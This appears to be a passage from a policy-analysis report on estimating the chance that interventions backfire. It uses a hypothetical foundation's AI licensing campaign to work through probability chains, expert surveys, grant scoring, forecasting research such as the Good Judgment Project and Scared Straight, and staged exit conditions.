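The staff can work out the first row by estimating each step on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened. Suppose they estimate a 50% chance that the law passes, a 40% chance that the regulator then can't recognise a dangerous model, a 50% chance that developers release models they would otherwise have held back, and an 80% chance that this outweighs the law's benefits. Multiplying these gives 8%. A colleague who disagrees can say which step they think is wrong. If a former official convinced the staff to raise the 40% to 70%, the row would rise to 14% and the total to 26%, which is the break-even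 figure. So the foundation should investigate the regulator's ability to hire before it spends much time on the other rows.

When a planner multiplies the probabilities of the steps leading to a harm, each extra step lowers the result, so describing a danger in great detail can make it look negligible. The staff should also estimate the probability of the whole chain directly and explain any large difference between the two estimates.

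The record should also include how easily the estimate could change. Schmied says his 60% estimate for AI safety work as a whole has very low "credal resilience", meaning that new information could easily change it. Two people may both write 20%, even though one has studied licensing for years and the other could change their estimate to 5% or 50% next week. More research is much more valuable to the second person.

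### Surveys that ask about harm

A survey can find wide support for a policy without showing how many people think it is harmful. In *New Survey*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues report that 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society overwhelmingly supported many safety practices, including outside audits and tests for dangerous capabilities. The experts rated how far they agreed with each practice. Someone who disagrees may think the practice is useless, too expensive or dangerous, and the rating doesn't distinguish between these.

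Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* asked a more useful question. In October and November 2022, the think tank invited 229 people it believed knew the subject, and 107 replied. The survey asked how they would feel about funding going to each of 53 goals, all more specific than "reduce the risk of an AI accident" but broader than a single project. Respondents could say they would feel bad about funding a goal, whereas a ranking would show only that they considered it a low priority. But they might feel bad because they expected the money to be wasted, so the answers aren't probabilities of harm. Rethink Priorities put the results in a separate folder, with rules about sharing them. The responses date from just before the release of ChatGPT and would be a poor guide to opinion today.

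In 2023 Open Philanthropy asked about the sign directly. It was about to invite proposals for measuring what AI systems can do in the real world, and the programme officer in charge expected this to speed up AI progress somewhat but to do more good than harm. To check that she was not falling prey to the unilateralist's curse, she asked 47 senior people in AI safety whether the funding would be positive or negative. Thirty replied:

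| View of the funding | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Positive or lean positive | 25 |
| No idea | 4 |
| Lean negative | 1 |
| Negative | 0 |

Their first instincts were less favourable, with 16 positive and 11 torn. One of the four who had no idea saw a good chance that such tests would create a false sense of security. A critic said an independent party should have run the survey, because the officer had a lot of influence over the field's funding, knew who had given which answer, and began her email by saying what she wanted to launch.

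These answers are also hard to read as probabilities, because respondents were asked to rate their confidence relative to how sure they usually were about disputed questions of AI strategy. Someone who was never more than 55% sure on such questions could give the most confident answer at 55%. One person who chose "positive" said they were not confident the funding was net positive, only as confident as they ever got. The 25 favourable answers would therefore be compatible with many harm probabilities above 40%. A survey for the licensing campaign should ask for the probability of harm as well as the verdict.

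### Models and scoring scales

Rethink Priorities (2023) included the chance of backfire in its cross-cause cost-effectiveness model, a software tool for comparing projects in global health, animal welfare and the prevention of existential catastrophes. Users can change the inputs. In one set of placeholder values, a huge project to prevent an AI catastrophe had a 97.3% chance of having no effect. If it did have an effect, there was a 30% chance of harm, and the harm would be 30% as large as the benefit.

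The foundation's staff are about equally worried that their campaign will backfire. They see a 65% chance that it has any effect and a 20% chance that it does harm, so if it has an effect, the chance that the effect is harmful is 31%. But they expect the harm to be one and a half times as large as the benefit. At that ratio, a project that has an effect breaks even when the chance that it is harmful is 40%, compared with 77% at the model's ratio. Two people can therefore agree about how likely a project is to backfire and still reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about how bad that would be.

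The model also has settings that give extra weight to bad outcomes. One user pointed out that the AI project had a negative value under almost all of them. The licensing campaign is just as sensitive to this weighting, since its expected value falls to zero if the foundation counts each unit of harm as 1.5 units.

Some funders score individual grants on a scale that includes harm. Managers at the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on AI safety and other long-term risks, score applications from −5 to +5. One manager assesses and scores the application, others may then add their own scores, and the fund approves it if the average meets a threshold. The threshold used to vary between 2.0 and 2.5, and the fund later raised it to 2.9.

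In principle, zero means that the grant is no better than burning the money, and a negative score means that it does net harm. But at least one manager usually gives a low positive score to a grant that seems slightly harmful, so that colleagues who are more confident in it can outvote that manager. This is considerate, but people reading the score would see weak support instead of suspected harm.

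The average can also hide disagreement. Scores of 5, 5, 5 and −3 average 3.0, the same as four scores of 3, so both applications would pass the 2.9 threshold. A fund worried about backfire could require a written reason for every negative score and discuss it before approving the grant, and could also publish it. In *Long Term Future Fund April 2019 grant decisions* (2019), the member most excited about a grant generally wrote the public explanation, so readers learn more about why the fund liked the grant than about what worried the other members.

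Donors get even less information about harm. EA Funds, which runs the Long-Term Future Fund, distinguishes the risk that a grant achieves little from the risk that it does significant damage, but the risk profiles it publishes for its funds cover only the first.

A negative score can stop a grant, which would count as a changed decision on the evidence ladder. But a scale with negative numbers doesn't show how often that happens, or whether the rejected grants would have done harm. Open Philanthropy's survey couldn't show this either, because the answers were favourable and the funding went ahead.

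### Combining several people's estimates

Everyone should fill in the whole record alone before any discussion, so that nobody adjusts their figures towards the director's. Someone can then circulate the records without names, and the group can discuss the reasons for the highest and lowest figures. Each person then writes a new estimate alone. The foundation should keep both rounds of estimates, since sudden agreement at 10% means little if nobody can say which argument changed their mind.

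This is close to the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then answer again. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) ran a two-round version called a Policy Delphi with European policymakers, researchers and campaign groups. They wanted to find the main tensions over AI governance, so disagreement among the experts was a useful result. The foundation could likewise use the second round to find out which disagreements remain after people exchange reasons.

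Suppose five people end up with harm probabilities of 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% and 50%. The mean is 20% and the median is 15%. Another common method, taking the geometric mean of the odds and converting it back to a probability, gives 16%. All three are below the break-even probability of 26%, so the choice of method doesn't affect the decision. If it did, the foundation would know the estimates were too scattered to settle the matter.

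Averaging each column of the record separately can give the wrong expected value. Suppose one person puts the chance of harm at 10% and its value at −5, and another puts them at 30% and −25. The averages are 20% and −15, the same as in the original example, and multiplying them gives an expected harm of −3. But the first person's expected harm is −0.5 and the second's is −7.5, which average −4. The campaign's expected value is then +0.5 instead of +1.5. Averaging the columns separately understates the expected harm whenever the people who think harm is more likely also think it would be worse. The foundation should calculate an expected value from each person's own figures and average those.

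A wide spread can have several causes. The person at 50% may know something the others don't, such as how quickly a similar regulator lost its staff. The group should then check the fact and estimate again. She may also be answering a different question, which clearer wording would fix. For example, she may be counting any harm instead of net harm, or comparing the law with a better law instead of with no campaign.

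Or she may have a different view of AI as a whole. Someone who thinks a loss of control is very unlikely will worry more about a law that leaves AI in the hands of two companies, and a few more facts about the regulator won't change that. The foundation should then report the range to its board and say which estimates are above the break-even figure. The board needs the range because an average of 20% suggests that the five people read the evidence in the same way if they all wrote about 20%, but if their estimates run from 5% to 50%, the decision depends on whom the board believes.

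### Odds barely better than even

Holden Karnofsky thinks anyone who writes down a 20% chance of harm is probably too optimistic. In the remark Schmied quotes, he puts the odds of doing good at "worse than 51/49". He expects people to always overestimate how reliably good their actions are, and the odds to get closer to even as people discover more considerations.

His first reason is that AI policy affects many things at once (*Quotes* sets out his reasons at more length). Most policies either concentrate power or spread it, and both carry serious dangers, so a policy that reduces one danger tends to increase another. Technical research has similar problems. A new method for detecting a scheming AI could draw people away from a better method and leave the world less safe, even though the researchers did what they set out to do. Karnofsky also thinks it is easier to make enemies in AI than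 in global health, because some coalition wants the opposite of almost any aim.

His odds would change the foundation's decision. If the campaign has a 49% chance of doing harm whenever it has an effect, the overall probability of harm is about 32%, and the expected value falls from +1.5 to about −1.5. If the foundation also expected harm and benefit to be equally large, the expected value would be just above zero.

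In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky describes a very similar case, a short period when people in AI safety were extremely keen on licensing. He believes that if Anthropic, where he now works, had come out in favour of it, licensing still would not have become law, and the company would have lost a lot of credibility and future influence. His family has a large financial stake in Anthropic, and he says listeners should take such incentives into account. Nobody can test his claim, but it points to a gap in the foundation's figures, because the staff assumed that the campaign has no effect if the bill fails. If a failed campaign makes the whole field lose credibility, part of that 35% belongs under harm.

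Karnofsky still thinks AI safety is a great cause and is excited to work in it, despite the near-even odds of doing good or harm. This is consistent if the stakes are high enough, since a 51% chance of +1,000 and a 49% chance of −1,000 have an expected value of +20. But overestimating the chance of a good outcome by one percentage point would reduce the true expected value to zero. He prefers safety measures that people can try out and make less burdensome, because large demands tend to provoke a large backlash.

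### The claim that no figure is justified

A more radical objection is that nobody can say whether the odds are above or below even. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, argues for this in three steps:

1. To prefer one action to another because of its effects on everyone, a person needs some reason to expect that an ideally informed and rational version of themselves would calculate a higher expected value for it. A rule of thumb isn't enough by itself.
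2. If the person's picture of the consequences is vague enough, they have no such reason. They can't even say that the two actions are equally good.
3. The picture is that vague for any pair of actions, above all because there are important consequences that nobody has thought of.

He concludes that concern for everyone's good never justifies preferring one action to another. Other reasons, such as honesty or compassion, still count.

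The last row of the foundation's record is an example. The staff put the chance of harm from something they had not thought of at 2%, but they could have written 0% or 10% with as much justification. With 0%, the total chance of harm is 18% and the expected value is +2; with 10%, they are 28% and −0.5. DiGiovanni would say that the campaign's expected value is the whole interval from −0.5 to +2, and that choosing one point in it is arbitrary.

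Unknown harms and unknown benefits sometimes cancel out, and a distinction from the philosopher Hilary Greaves helps to show when. Helping a stranger across the road might, through a long series of accidents, lead to the birth of a dictator, but it might just as easily prevent one, so it is reasonable to ignore both possibilities. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness. In complex cluelessness, there are specific reasons to expect both good and bad effects, with no clear way to weigh them. Licensing is a complex case, because it plausibly makes AI companies easier to regulate and plausibly gives a few of them too much power.

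DiGiovanni adds that even unknown effects don't necessarily cancel out. If staff discover a new harm, that should change what they expect of undiscovered harms. He also thinks the considerations people notice are a biased sample, for instance because they notice the ones that interest them. A backfire pre-mortem adds its own bias because it covers only harms, so the foundation should also look for benefits it has missed, as GiveWell's red team did.

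Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill have replied that unknown consequences are no more of a problem for expected values than ordinary uncertainty is, because in both cases people lack information but can still weigh the possibilities. They also doubt that any reasonable set of probabilities would make work on AI risk almost worthless per dollar. DiGiovanni answers that people can weigh outcomes they can describe, but not ones they have never thought of. He also thinks Greaves and MacAskill underestimate how easily such work could backfire.

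Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objects that people also face unknown consequences in everyday life and are presumably not clueless there. DiGiovanni replies that in everyday choices people can rely on mechanisms they understand well or on a record of success in similar cases. Predictions about the long-term future have neither, and people trying to improve it have repeatedly discovered considerations that reversed their view of what helps. Another critic, Lewis, argues that intuitions only have to be slightly better than chance to be useful. DiGiovanni answers that there is no direct evidence that they are better than chance on questions this large.

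Other critics reject his first step and say that it sets too high a standard for a justified choice. The standard is higher than the one most foundations apply. DiGiovanni's argument is about consequences for everyone, everywhere and for all time, whereas the foundation only aims to make an AI catastrophe less likely. It can leave aside whether a future without the catastrophe would be good. But this removes only part of the problem, so the last row stays in the record. DiGiovanni thinks people are also unaware of much that determines whether a project makes a given outcome more or less likely.

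Imprecise figures can still be useful. If one staff member puts the chance of a weak regulator at 20% and another puts it at 70%, they can see from the record what to investigate, even if both guessed at the last row. Without the record, they might have learned only that they disagreed about the campaign.

The foundation can also compare two versions of its plan without knowing whether either is worth pursuing. Suppose it extends the bill to models that companies use internally, which removes the 4% chance of harm from that source. The expected value then rises by 0.6 if those cases now have no effect, and by 1.0 if they become benefits. The improvement is the same whether the last row is 0%, 2% or 10%, as long as it is the same for both versions. By DiGiovanni's own rule, one option is better than another if it does better under every reasonable way of filling in the unknowns. He could reply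 that the amendment may also have undiscovered effects, such as persuading a company to move its research abroad. The foundation would have to look into that, but it is a much smaller question than whether the whole campaign does more good than harm.

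## How well people predict which interventions do harm

The foundation's 20% chance of harm is a forecast, and it is useful only if people can make that kind of forecast well. Most research on forecasting tests whether people can predict events, such as the licensing bill passing by 2030. Predicting the effect of the law requires comparing a world with it to a world without it. The size of the effect is how far apart those worlds are, and the sign is which one is better. A small error can reverse the sign, so it isn't necessarily easier to predict than the size, even though it has only two possible answers. Someone who expects an effect of +1 when the truth is −1 is off by only 2 but has recommended a harmful plan, while someone who expects +20 when the truth is +10 is off by 10 and has still recommended a good one.

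### Forecasting events

The best evidence on how well people predict events comes from a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a research agency serving the US intelligence services, sponsored from 2011. Five university groups competed to give the most accurate probabilities for questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office in Italy before 1 January 2012. The winning group, the Good Judgment Project, also ran experiments on its own forecasters. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports the results for the first two years, which covered 199 questions.

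The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score. Let pᵢ be the probability that a forecaster gives to answer i, and let oᵢ be 1 if that answer turns out to be right and 0 if it doesn't. Then:

Brier score = Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 2. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02 if it happens and 1.62 if it doesn't, so confident mistakes make the score much worse. Someone who answers 50% to every yes-or-no question scores 0.50.

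Mellers and colleagues randomly assigned most forecasters to work alone or in teams, with or without a short online course in probability. The course taught them to look for similar past cases, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. The researchers also put the best 2% from the first year, whom they called superforecasters, into five teams of 12. The table gives average second-year scores for questions open for at least a month.

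| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| In teams, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| In teams, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Teams did better than people working alone at every stage. In the first year, some people worked alone but saw the spread of everyone else's forecasts. They did better than those who worked alone without seeing it, but worse than teams, which suggests that a foundation should circulate its staff's reasons as well as their numbers. The superforecasters kept their lead in the second year, so their first-year results were not just luck. In *Forecasting tournaments*, Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) also credit their group's win to better algorithms for combining forecasts.

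Training had a smaller but lasting effect. The course took at most about an hour, and over four years of the tournament, trained forecasters' scores were 6–12% better than untrained forecasters'. In the last year, trained forecasters noted which lessons they had used, and forecasts based on similar past cases tended to be more accurate. For the licensing campaign, that means finding out how many engineers other new regulators kept before estimating how many this one would keep.

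Another course, which the researchers tried only in the first year, resembled a pre-mortem. It taught people to imagine more possible futures and consider how each might come about. Those who took it were more accurate than people with no training but less accurate than people trained in probability. A later analysis of the more active forecasters found no difference between the two courses. This is some evidence that imagining more possibilities improves accuracy, but the course also covered common biases, which may explain part of the improvement.

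### Why strategy questions are harder

The tournament questions stayed open for an average of 102 days, and accuracy depended heavily on how soon the answer was due. Untrained individuals averaged a score of 0.46 in the first week, which is what someone would earn on yes-or-no questions by always giving the right answer a 52% chance. The superforecasters' first-week score corresponds to about 65%, and their last-week score to about 81%. Most questions had only two possible answers, and those with more were harder. The foundation wants to know about the 2030s, and a tournament this short can't show how accurately anyone predicts that far ahead.

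Nobody can observe what would have happened without an intervention, so people cannot see directly whether it helped or did harm. Tournament forecasters could update their estimates whenever they wanted and see their standing on a leader board. A programme officer may work in AI policy for 20 years without learning whether any of her judgements about which interventions help or harm were right.

Staff can partly avoid this problem by replacing a vague fear with events that other people can check, as Bright Line Watch does in its surveys of experts on American democracy. In *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events*, Little gives the example of election disputes leading to political violence that kills more than ten people. If the fear is that an AI regulator will be weak, the event might be that it loses a third of its engineers within two years. But predicting that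 event still leaves open whether the law would do harm if the engineers left.

Specialists have a poor record of forecasting slow social trends, which are closer to the foundation's subject than elections are. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* reports a tournament in which 86 teams of social scientists received past data on a trend and forecast it month by month for a year. A second tournament six months later had 120 teams. On average, the scientists were no more accurate than simple statistical methods, such as projecting the historical average, or the combined guesses of 802 members of the public. Teams did better if they had expertise in the subject, came from several disciplines, used simple models and relied on past data.

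### Forecasting the results of experiments

People can forecast an event without knowing what causes it, so researchers test whether they can predict effects by asking them to guess an experiment's results before seeing them. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2017) had nearly 10,000 online workers press two keys alternately for ten minutes under one of 18 conditions. Some conditions offered money for each batch of key presses, while others gave money to charity or told workers how other people had done. The researchers showed 208 academics the results of three conditions and asked them to predict the other 15.

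The average of the academics' forecasts was good. It had a correlation of 0.77 with the actual results and was typically wrong by about 5% of the workers' output. Its error was 93 points, compared with an average of 169 for individual academics, and it was more accurate than 96% of them. Averaging the forecasts of just five academics cut the error to 114 points.

Credentials did little to identify good forecasters. Full professors and highly cited researchers were no more accurate than their colleagues, and having written a paper on the topic didn't help. Undergraduates, MBA students and online workers made larger errors than the academics but ranked the conditions by effectiveness just as well. So the foundation would probably gain more from asking five sensible people than from looking for the best expert. However, pressing keys is a very simple task, and the academics knew three of the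 results, while people forecasting the effects of an AI licensing law wouldn't have three earlier laws to use as benchmarks.

*Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) covers a much wider range of research. It includes all 100 projects posted between 2020 and 2024 on a website for predicting social science results. The projects received 53,298 forecasts, and 66 of the projects had results. Again the average forecast was quite informative, and expertise in the field did not increase accuracy. More confident forecasters were less accurate, so a foundation should be careful about deferring to whoever sounds most certain that the licensing law would help.

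Practical experience may not help either. In *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public* (2024), Broockman, Kalla and colleagues asked people who work for campaigns, polling firms and advocacy groups to predict the effects of 172 messages on 21 issues. The professionals did no better than members of the public, according to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024). In 2021, Katherine Milkman and colleagues tested 54 programmes meant to get members of an American gym chain to exercise more, and outside forecasters could not predict which would work best.

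*When Predicting Climate-Relevant Intervention Effectiveness, Academics Outperform the Public* found that 242 academics predicted the effectiveness of 11 attempts to change people's views and behaviour on climate change more accurately than 574 laypeople did. But the academics were no more accurate than a simple heuristic.

### How optimism can hide a backfire

Forecasters tend to expect interventions to work better than they do. DellaVigna and Vivalt found this across the projects they studied, and *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) reports that behavioural scientists systematically overestimate the effectiveness of behavioural interventions. In *Politicizing mask-wearing*, 1,034 people predicted how seven pro-mask messages would affect Republicans and Democrats. Laypeople, academics and practitioners all overestimated the effects.

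This optimism is a reason to lower forecasts, but it matters how. Suppose a forecaster adds 5 to the true effect of every programme:

| Programme | True effect | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| A | −2 | +3 |
| B | +1 | +6 |
| C | +4 | +9 |

The forecasts correlate perfectly with the true effects and rank the programmes correctly, but the forecaster has recommended a harmful programme. If the forecaster had instead doubled every effect, programme A's forecast would be −4 and all three signs would be right. A high correlation therefore doesn't show that people can spot backfire. The headline results in this research are mostly correlations, average errors and rankings, and researchers much less often report the share of signs that forecasters got right.

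Doubling the estimated benefit but not the harm can still make a campaign look worthwhile when its expected value is negative. The foundation's staff expect +10 if the licensing campaign works and −15 if it backfires. If the true benefit is +5 and their other figures are correct, the expected value falls from +1.5 to −0.75, and the break-even harm probability falls from 26% to about 16%. If they have also exaggerated the harm by the same factor, the expected value stays positive. The foundation should therefore ask which figure its staff have more reason to exaggerate, which is probably the benefit, since they have spent a year designing the campaign.

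*Predicting Social Science Results* (Evans, Imai and Toussaert, 2025) collects 104 papers containing forecasts of research findings, and includes a case where forecasters predicted the wrong direction of an effect. In that experiment, researchers handed supposedly lost wallets to strangers and counted how many the strangers returned to the owner.

| | No money | $13 | $94 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return rate economists predicted | 69% | 69% | 66% |
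| Actual return rate | 39% | 57% | 66% |

The economists predicted exactly how often people would return wallets containing $94. But they expected money to make people slightly less likely to return a wallet, and it made them much more likely to. To predict the direction of the effect, they also needed to know how often people return empty wallets, just as the foundation needs to know what would happen without a law.

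Evans and colleagues also checked whether forecasts can identify the better of two policies, and found that some ways of combining forecasts do better than guessing. Those methods would help the foundation choose between two drafts of its bill, but they wouldn't show whether either draft is better than no law.

### Counting the warnings that people miss

Even the percentage of programmes that people correctly classify as good or harmful could mislead. Suppose 10 of 100 programmes do harm. Someone who calls every programme good is right 90% of the time but identifies none of the harmful ones. Someone who calls 24 programmes harmful, and is right about six of them, identifies most of the harmful programmes. But she is right only 78% of the time overall, because she misses four harmful programmes and wrongly calls 18 good ones harmful.

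Her warnings would still need checking, because a warning raises the chance that a programme is harmful from 10% to only 25%. For a plan like the licensing campaign, that would be close to the break-even figure of 26%. A warning would therefore justify a closer look before the foundation spends $10 million, but wouldn't be enough to reject the campaign.

A foundation may hear more warnings from some kinds of experts than from others. Chu, Voelkel and colleagues (2024), in *Academics Are More Specific, and Practitioners More Sensitive, in Forecasting Interventions*, compared experts' predictions about ways to strengthen Americans' support for democracy. Practitioners were more sensitive, meaning they recognised more of the interventions that worked, while academics were more specific, meaning they recognised more of those that didn't. Someone who expects everything to work would also be very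 sensitive, so the practitioners' advantage may not reflect better judgement. An intervention that doesn't work may be useless rather than harmful, and even a specific forecaster may be unable to tell which.

### Whether anyone foresaw Scared Straight

Scared Straight is a useful test of foresight because researchers measured the harm it did. The best-known programme began in the 1970s at Rahway State Prison in New Jersey, where prisoners serving long sentences shouted at visiting teenagers and told them in brutal detail what happens to inmates. An Academy Award-winning documentary made the programme famous in 1978, and other states copied the idea.

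Evidence against such visits already existed. In a 1967 trial described in the systematic review of these programmes, Michigan's corrections department randomly assigned 60 delinquent boys to tour a reformatory or stay away. Of those who toured, 43% got into trouble again, compared with 17% of the others, but the department said little about this in its own report. When the criminologist James Finckenauer later tested the New Jersey programme, 41% of participants committed new offences, compared with 11% of the control group. Both trials were small, but when the reviewers pooled seven trials, they also found more offending among participants.

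No one seems to have recorded a forecast of harm before the Michigan trial. It is easy now to suggest that some of the boys admired the prisoners or treated the visit as a test of toughness. A backfire pre-mortem could have produced either idea in 1966, but it couldn't have shown that the visits would do harm. The trial gave the first real evidence of that, and planners could have looked it up from 1967 onwards. With 60 boys, chance could account for part of the difference, but nobody who knew the result could reasonably have put the probability of harm near zero.

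People can also discount unfavorable evidence. Political scientists asked 280 academics and policy researchers in the United States and Pakistan to predict the effect of a scheme in which members of a Pakistani provincial assembly sent recorded phone messages to voters. The scheme had no significant effect in a pilot or in the full experiment. The average forecasts were often more than five times as large as the real effects, and even people who knew the pilot's result were too optimistic. Only those who didn't consider themselves experts in the subject lowered their forecasts after hearing about the pilot. So a foundation that finds a trial like the Michigan one may need someone other than its specialists to decide how much the trial should change its plan.

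### When a mistake about pace reverses the sign

Any forecast about AI strategy includes a forecast of how AI will develop. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which organised the adversarial collaboration on AI risk, said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating AI progress. Benchmarks are standard sets of test problems. A model can do well on them before it can do comparable work or cause comparable harm in the world, so they are better evidence of how quickly test scores rise than of when a catastrophe becomes possible.

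An error about pace can turn a good plan into a harmful one. Suppose the licensing law would come into force in four years, and the regulator would then need two more years to become competent. If the first models capable of causing a catastrophe arrive in ten years, the regulator will have practised on weaker ones, and the campaign is worth +10. If they arrive in five, an inexperienced regulator will approve them and customers will trust its approval, so the campaign is worth −15. With p as the chance of the slower pace, the expected value is:

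10p − 15(1 − p)

The expected value is zero when p, the probability of the slower pace, is 60%. Staff who put p at 70% will calculate an expected value of +2.5 and go ahead. If the true figure is 50%, the expected value is −2.5, and the staff will have chosen a harmful plan because they were wrong about AI, even though they understood the law, the regulator and the customers perfectly.

Forecasters tend to overestimate what interventions will achieve and to underestimate the pace of AI. In this campaign, both errors would make staff too optimistic about their law. For other plans, the errors could partly cancel. If the foundation is considering a fund for emergency model testing that could start next month, faster AI progress might make the fund more valuable than staff expect.

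The foundation can use this without knowing the true pace, by working out the sign of a plan's effect for several arrival dates and seeing where it changes. If the effect is positive whether dangerous models arrive in three years or in 15, the dispute about pace matters less. If the sign changes at about six years, as it does here, the foundation should either find a version that works sooner or be very sure of its dates.

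### AI systems as forecasters

Evans and colleagues list cost among the drawbacks of collecting forecasts and mention language models as a possible solution. Models could produce hundreds of forecasts for the price of one expert's time. But a model that predicts events well may still misjudge harm. For example, it might correctly forecast that a licensing bill will pass and that the regulator will lose its engineers, but be wrong about whether the law does more good than harm.

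*Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (2026) tested how language models predict the sign of an effect. Acting as expert economists, the models read a description of the setting, a treatment and an outcome. They then predicted whether the treatment would raise the outcome, lower it, have no significant effect, or have effects that varied between groups or between analyses. In another version, the models also read about related cases, where the effect might have had a different sign. A foundation could offer its human forecasters the same four answers, since they might otherwise call a plan good when they expect it to do nothing.

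Ideological bias, the subject of that research, would be a particular problem for predicting an effect's sign, meaning whether an intervention helps or harms. Averaging five academics' forecasts worked well for DellaVigna and Pope because much of the individual error was random and cancelled out. If a model tends to overpredict the success of regulation, averaging 500 of its forecasts will not remove that bias. The foundation could at least check for this by describing the same policy in the language each political side would use and seeing whether the predicted sign changes.

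Some researchers instead use language models to simulate survey respondents, and compare the answers with those of real people. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) disputes that a close match shows a model can predict how an intervention will change people's answers. Suppose 60% of real voters support AI licensing, but only 55% do after reading a message that links it to one political party. A model simulating the same voters produces 60% without the message and 62% with it. Both figures look realistic, but the model predicts that the message raises support when it actually lowers it. Researchers who test a model on published experiments also have to make sure that the results weren't in its training data.

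### How much weight a harm probability can bear

The estimate that a weak regulator would do net harm came from multiplying four figures. The foundation has much better reason to trust some of these figures than others.

| Step | Estimate | What staff have to predict | Support for the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The law passes | 50% | An event with a clear answer | Good near the vote, weaker years ahead |
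| The regulator can't recognise a dangerous model | 40% | An event, once staff define it | Some, if they study similar regulators |
| Developers release models they would have held back | 50% | An effect on companies' behaviour | Weak, because it depends on what they would have done anyway |
| The harm outweighs the law's benefits | 80% | A sign | Very little |

The result is 8%, and the least reliable figure affects it as much as the most reliable one. If the 80% in the last row should be 40%, the result falls to 4%. Training, teamwork and averaging will mostly improve the estimates in the first two rows. The foundation should still use these techniques, but they would make the final figure look more reliable than it is.

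Even a long record of similar decisions would not justify much precision. Telling a true harm rate of 20% from one of 26% would require the outcomes of nearly 200 comparable campaigns. The difference would also have little effect on a forecaster's Brier score. If the true rate is 26%, a forecaster who always says 20% scores on average only 0.007 worse than one who always says 26%. In the second year of the tournament, by comparison, the gap between trained and untrained individuals in the first week was 0.04.

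The foundation should treat 20% and 26% as equal and look at what would change the estimate substantially. If several people independently estimate 50% or more and can point to similar laws that did harm, the foundation has a strong reason to stop or redesign the campaign. An estimate of 3% also deserves weight if it rests on many similar laws that did no harm, but not if it only means that nobody on the staff could think of a way for the campaign to go wrong.

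Most AI policies have few similar cases, so an estimated probability of harm is mainly useful for deciding what to discuss first. Comparisons between drafts of a bill deserve a little more trust, since people are often better at ranking options than at judging how good each one is. Evans and colleagues found only limited evidence on the effects of collecting forecasts, so it is unclear whether these estimates and comparisons lead to better decisions.

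## Staged commitments and exit conditions

If nobody can reliably forecast whether the licensing campaign will do harm, the foundation can spend part of the money, see what happens, and then decide about the rest. This helps only if a warning arrives before most of the damage and the foundation acts on it. An exit condition helps with the second requirement by settling in advance what would make the foundation stop. People often put more into a failing plan instead of stopping, and AI companies that set conditions for stopping their own work have since rewritten those conditions.

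### The parts of an exit condition

A usable exit condition has an indicator, a threshold, a date and a named person who decides. It should also state what happens if nobody decides, and what the planners will do about the people who relied on them and the promises they haven't kept. "We will stop if the campaign turns out to be harmful" is too vague to use, because staff who have worked on the campaign for a year can easily find a reason to think that it isn't harmful, or that it is too early to tell.

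Suppose the foundation splits its campaign into two stages. In the first year it spends $1.5 million on research, drafting and private meetings with legislators. The public campaign takes the other three years and the remaining $8.5 million. The exit condition between the two stages could look like this:

| Part | Exit condition for the licensing campaign |
|---|---|
| Indicator | The number of legislators from each main party who have agreed in writing to sponsor the bill, and the regulator's budget in the latest draft |
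| Threshold | Fewer than three sponsors from either party, or no guaranteed money for engineers |
| Date | The last working day of month 12, before any public campaigning |
| Person who decides | A board member who took no part in approving the campaign |
| Default | The $8.5 million stays in the bank unless she releases it in writing |
| People and promises | Staff get six months' pay; partner groups know from the start that only the first year is certain; the foundation tells its sponsors why it is leaving |

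The threshold has to be specific enough that a supporter and an opponent of the campaign would interpret it the same way. "Support from both parties" is too vague, because staff could count a friendly meeting as support. The date prevents staff from waiting indefinitely for a third sponsor who seems close to agreeing.

The default matters because boards put off unpleasant decisions. This condition requires approval before the money is released, so a postponed meeting delays the campaign. If the money were released unless someone objected, the campaign would go ahead even when the board postponed its meeting.

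The last row matters because employees who would lose their jobs on exit have a reason to interpret the indicator in the plan's favor. The exit can also backfire, so it needs the same check as the plan. If the foundation stops working on a half-finished bill, for example, a sponsor may pass it without the clauses that made it safe.

### What an early warning is worth

The foundation had earlier estimated that the campaign had an expected value of +1.5 and a 20% chance of causing harm. Most of that 20% came from two routes, a split between the parties (6%) and a weak regulator (8%). If the warning appears in every case of a party split and in three-quarters of the weak-regulator cases, it covers 12 of the 20 percentage points, or 60% of the harmful cases. Suppose it also appears as a false alarm in 20% of the cases without harm.

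| Result of the full campaign | Chance | With a warning | Without a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit (+10) | 45% | 9% | 36% |
| No effect | 35% | 7% | 28% |
| Harm (−15) | 20% | 12% | 8% |
| Total | 100% | 28% | 72% |

After a warning, the chance of harm is 12 ÷ 28, or 43%. Without one it is 8 ÷ 72, or 11%. Going ahead after a warning has an expected value of about −3.2, so the foundation should stop. If it stops whenever the warning appears and otherwise continues, the plan as a whole is worth:

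(0.36 × 10) − (0.08 × 15) = 3.6 − 1.2 = +2.4

The exit condition raises the expected value by 0.9 units. It avoids 1.8 units of expected harm but gives up 0.9 units of expected benefit, because some of the campaigns it stops would have done good. This gain does not include the cost of the first stage, so the foundation should pay at most 0.9 units for staging.

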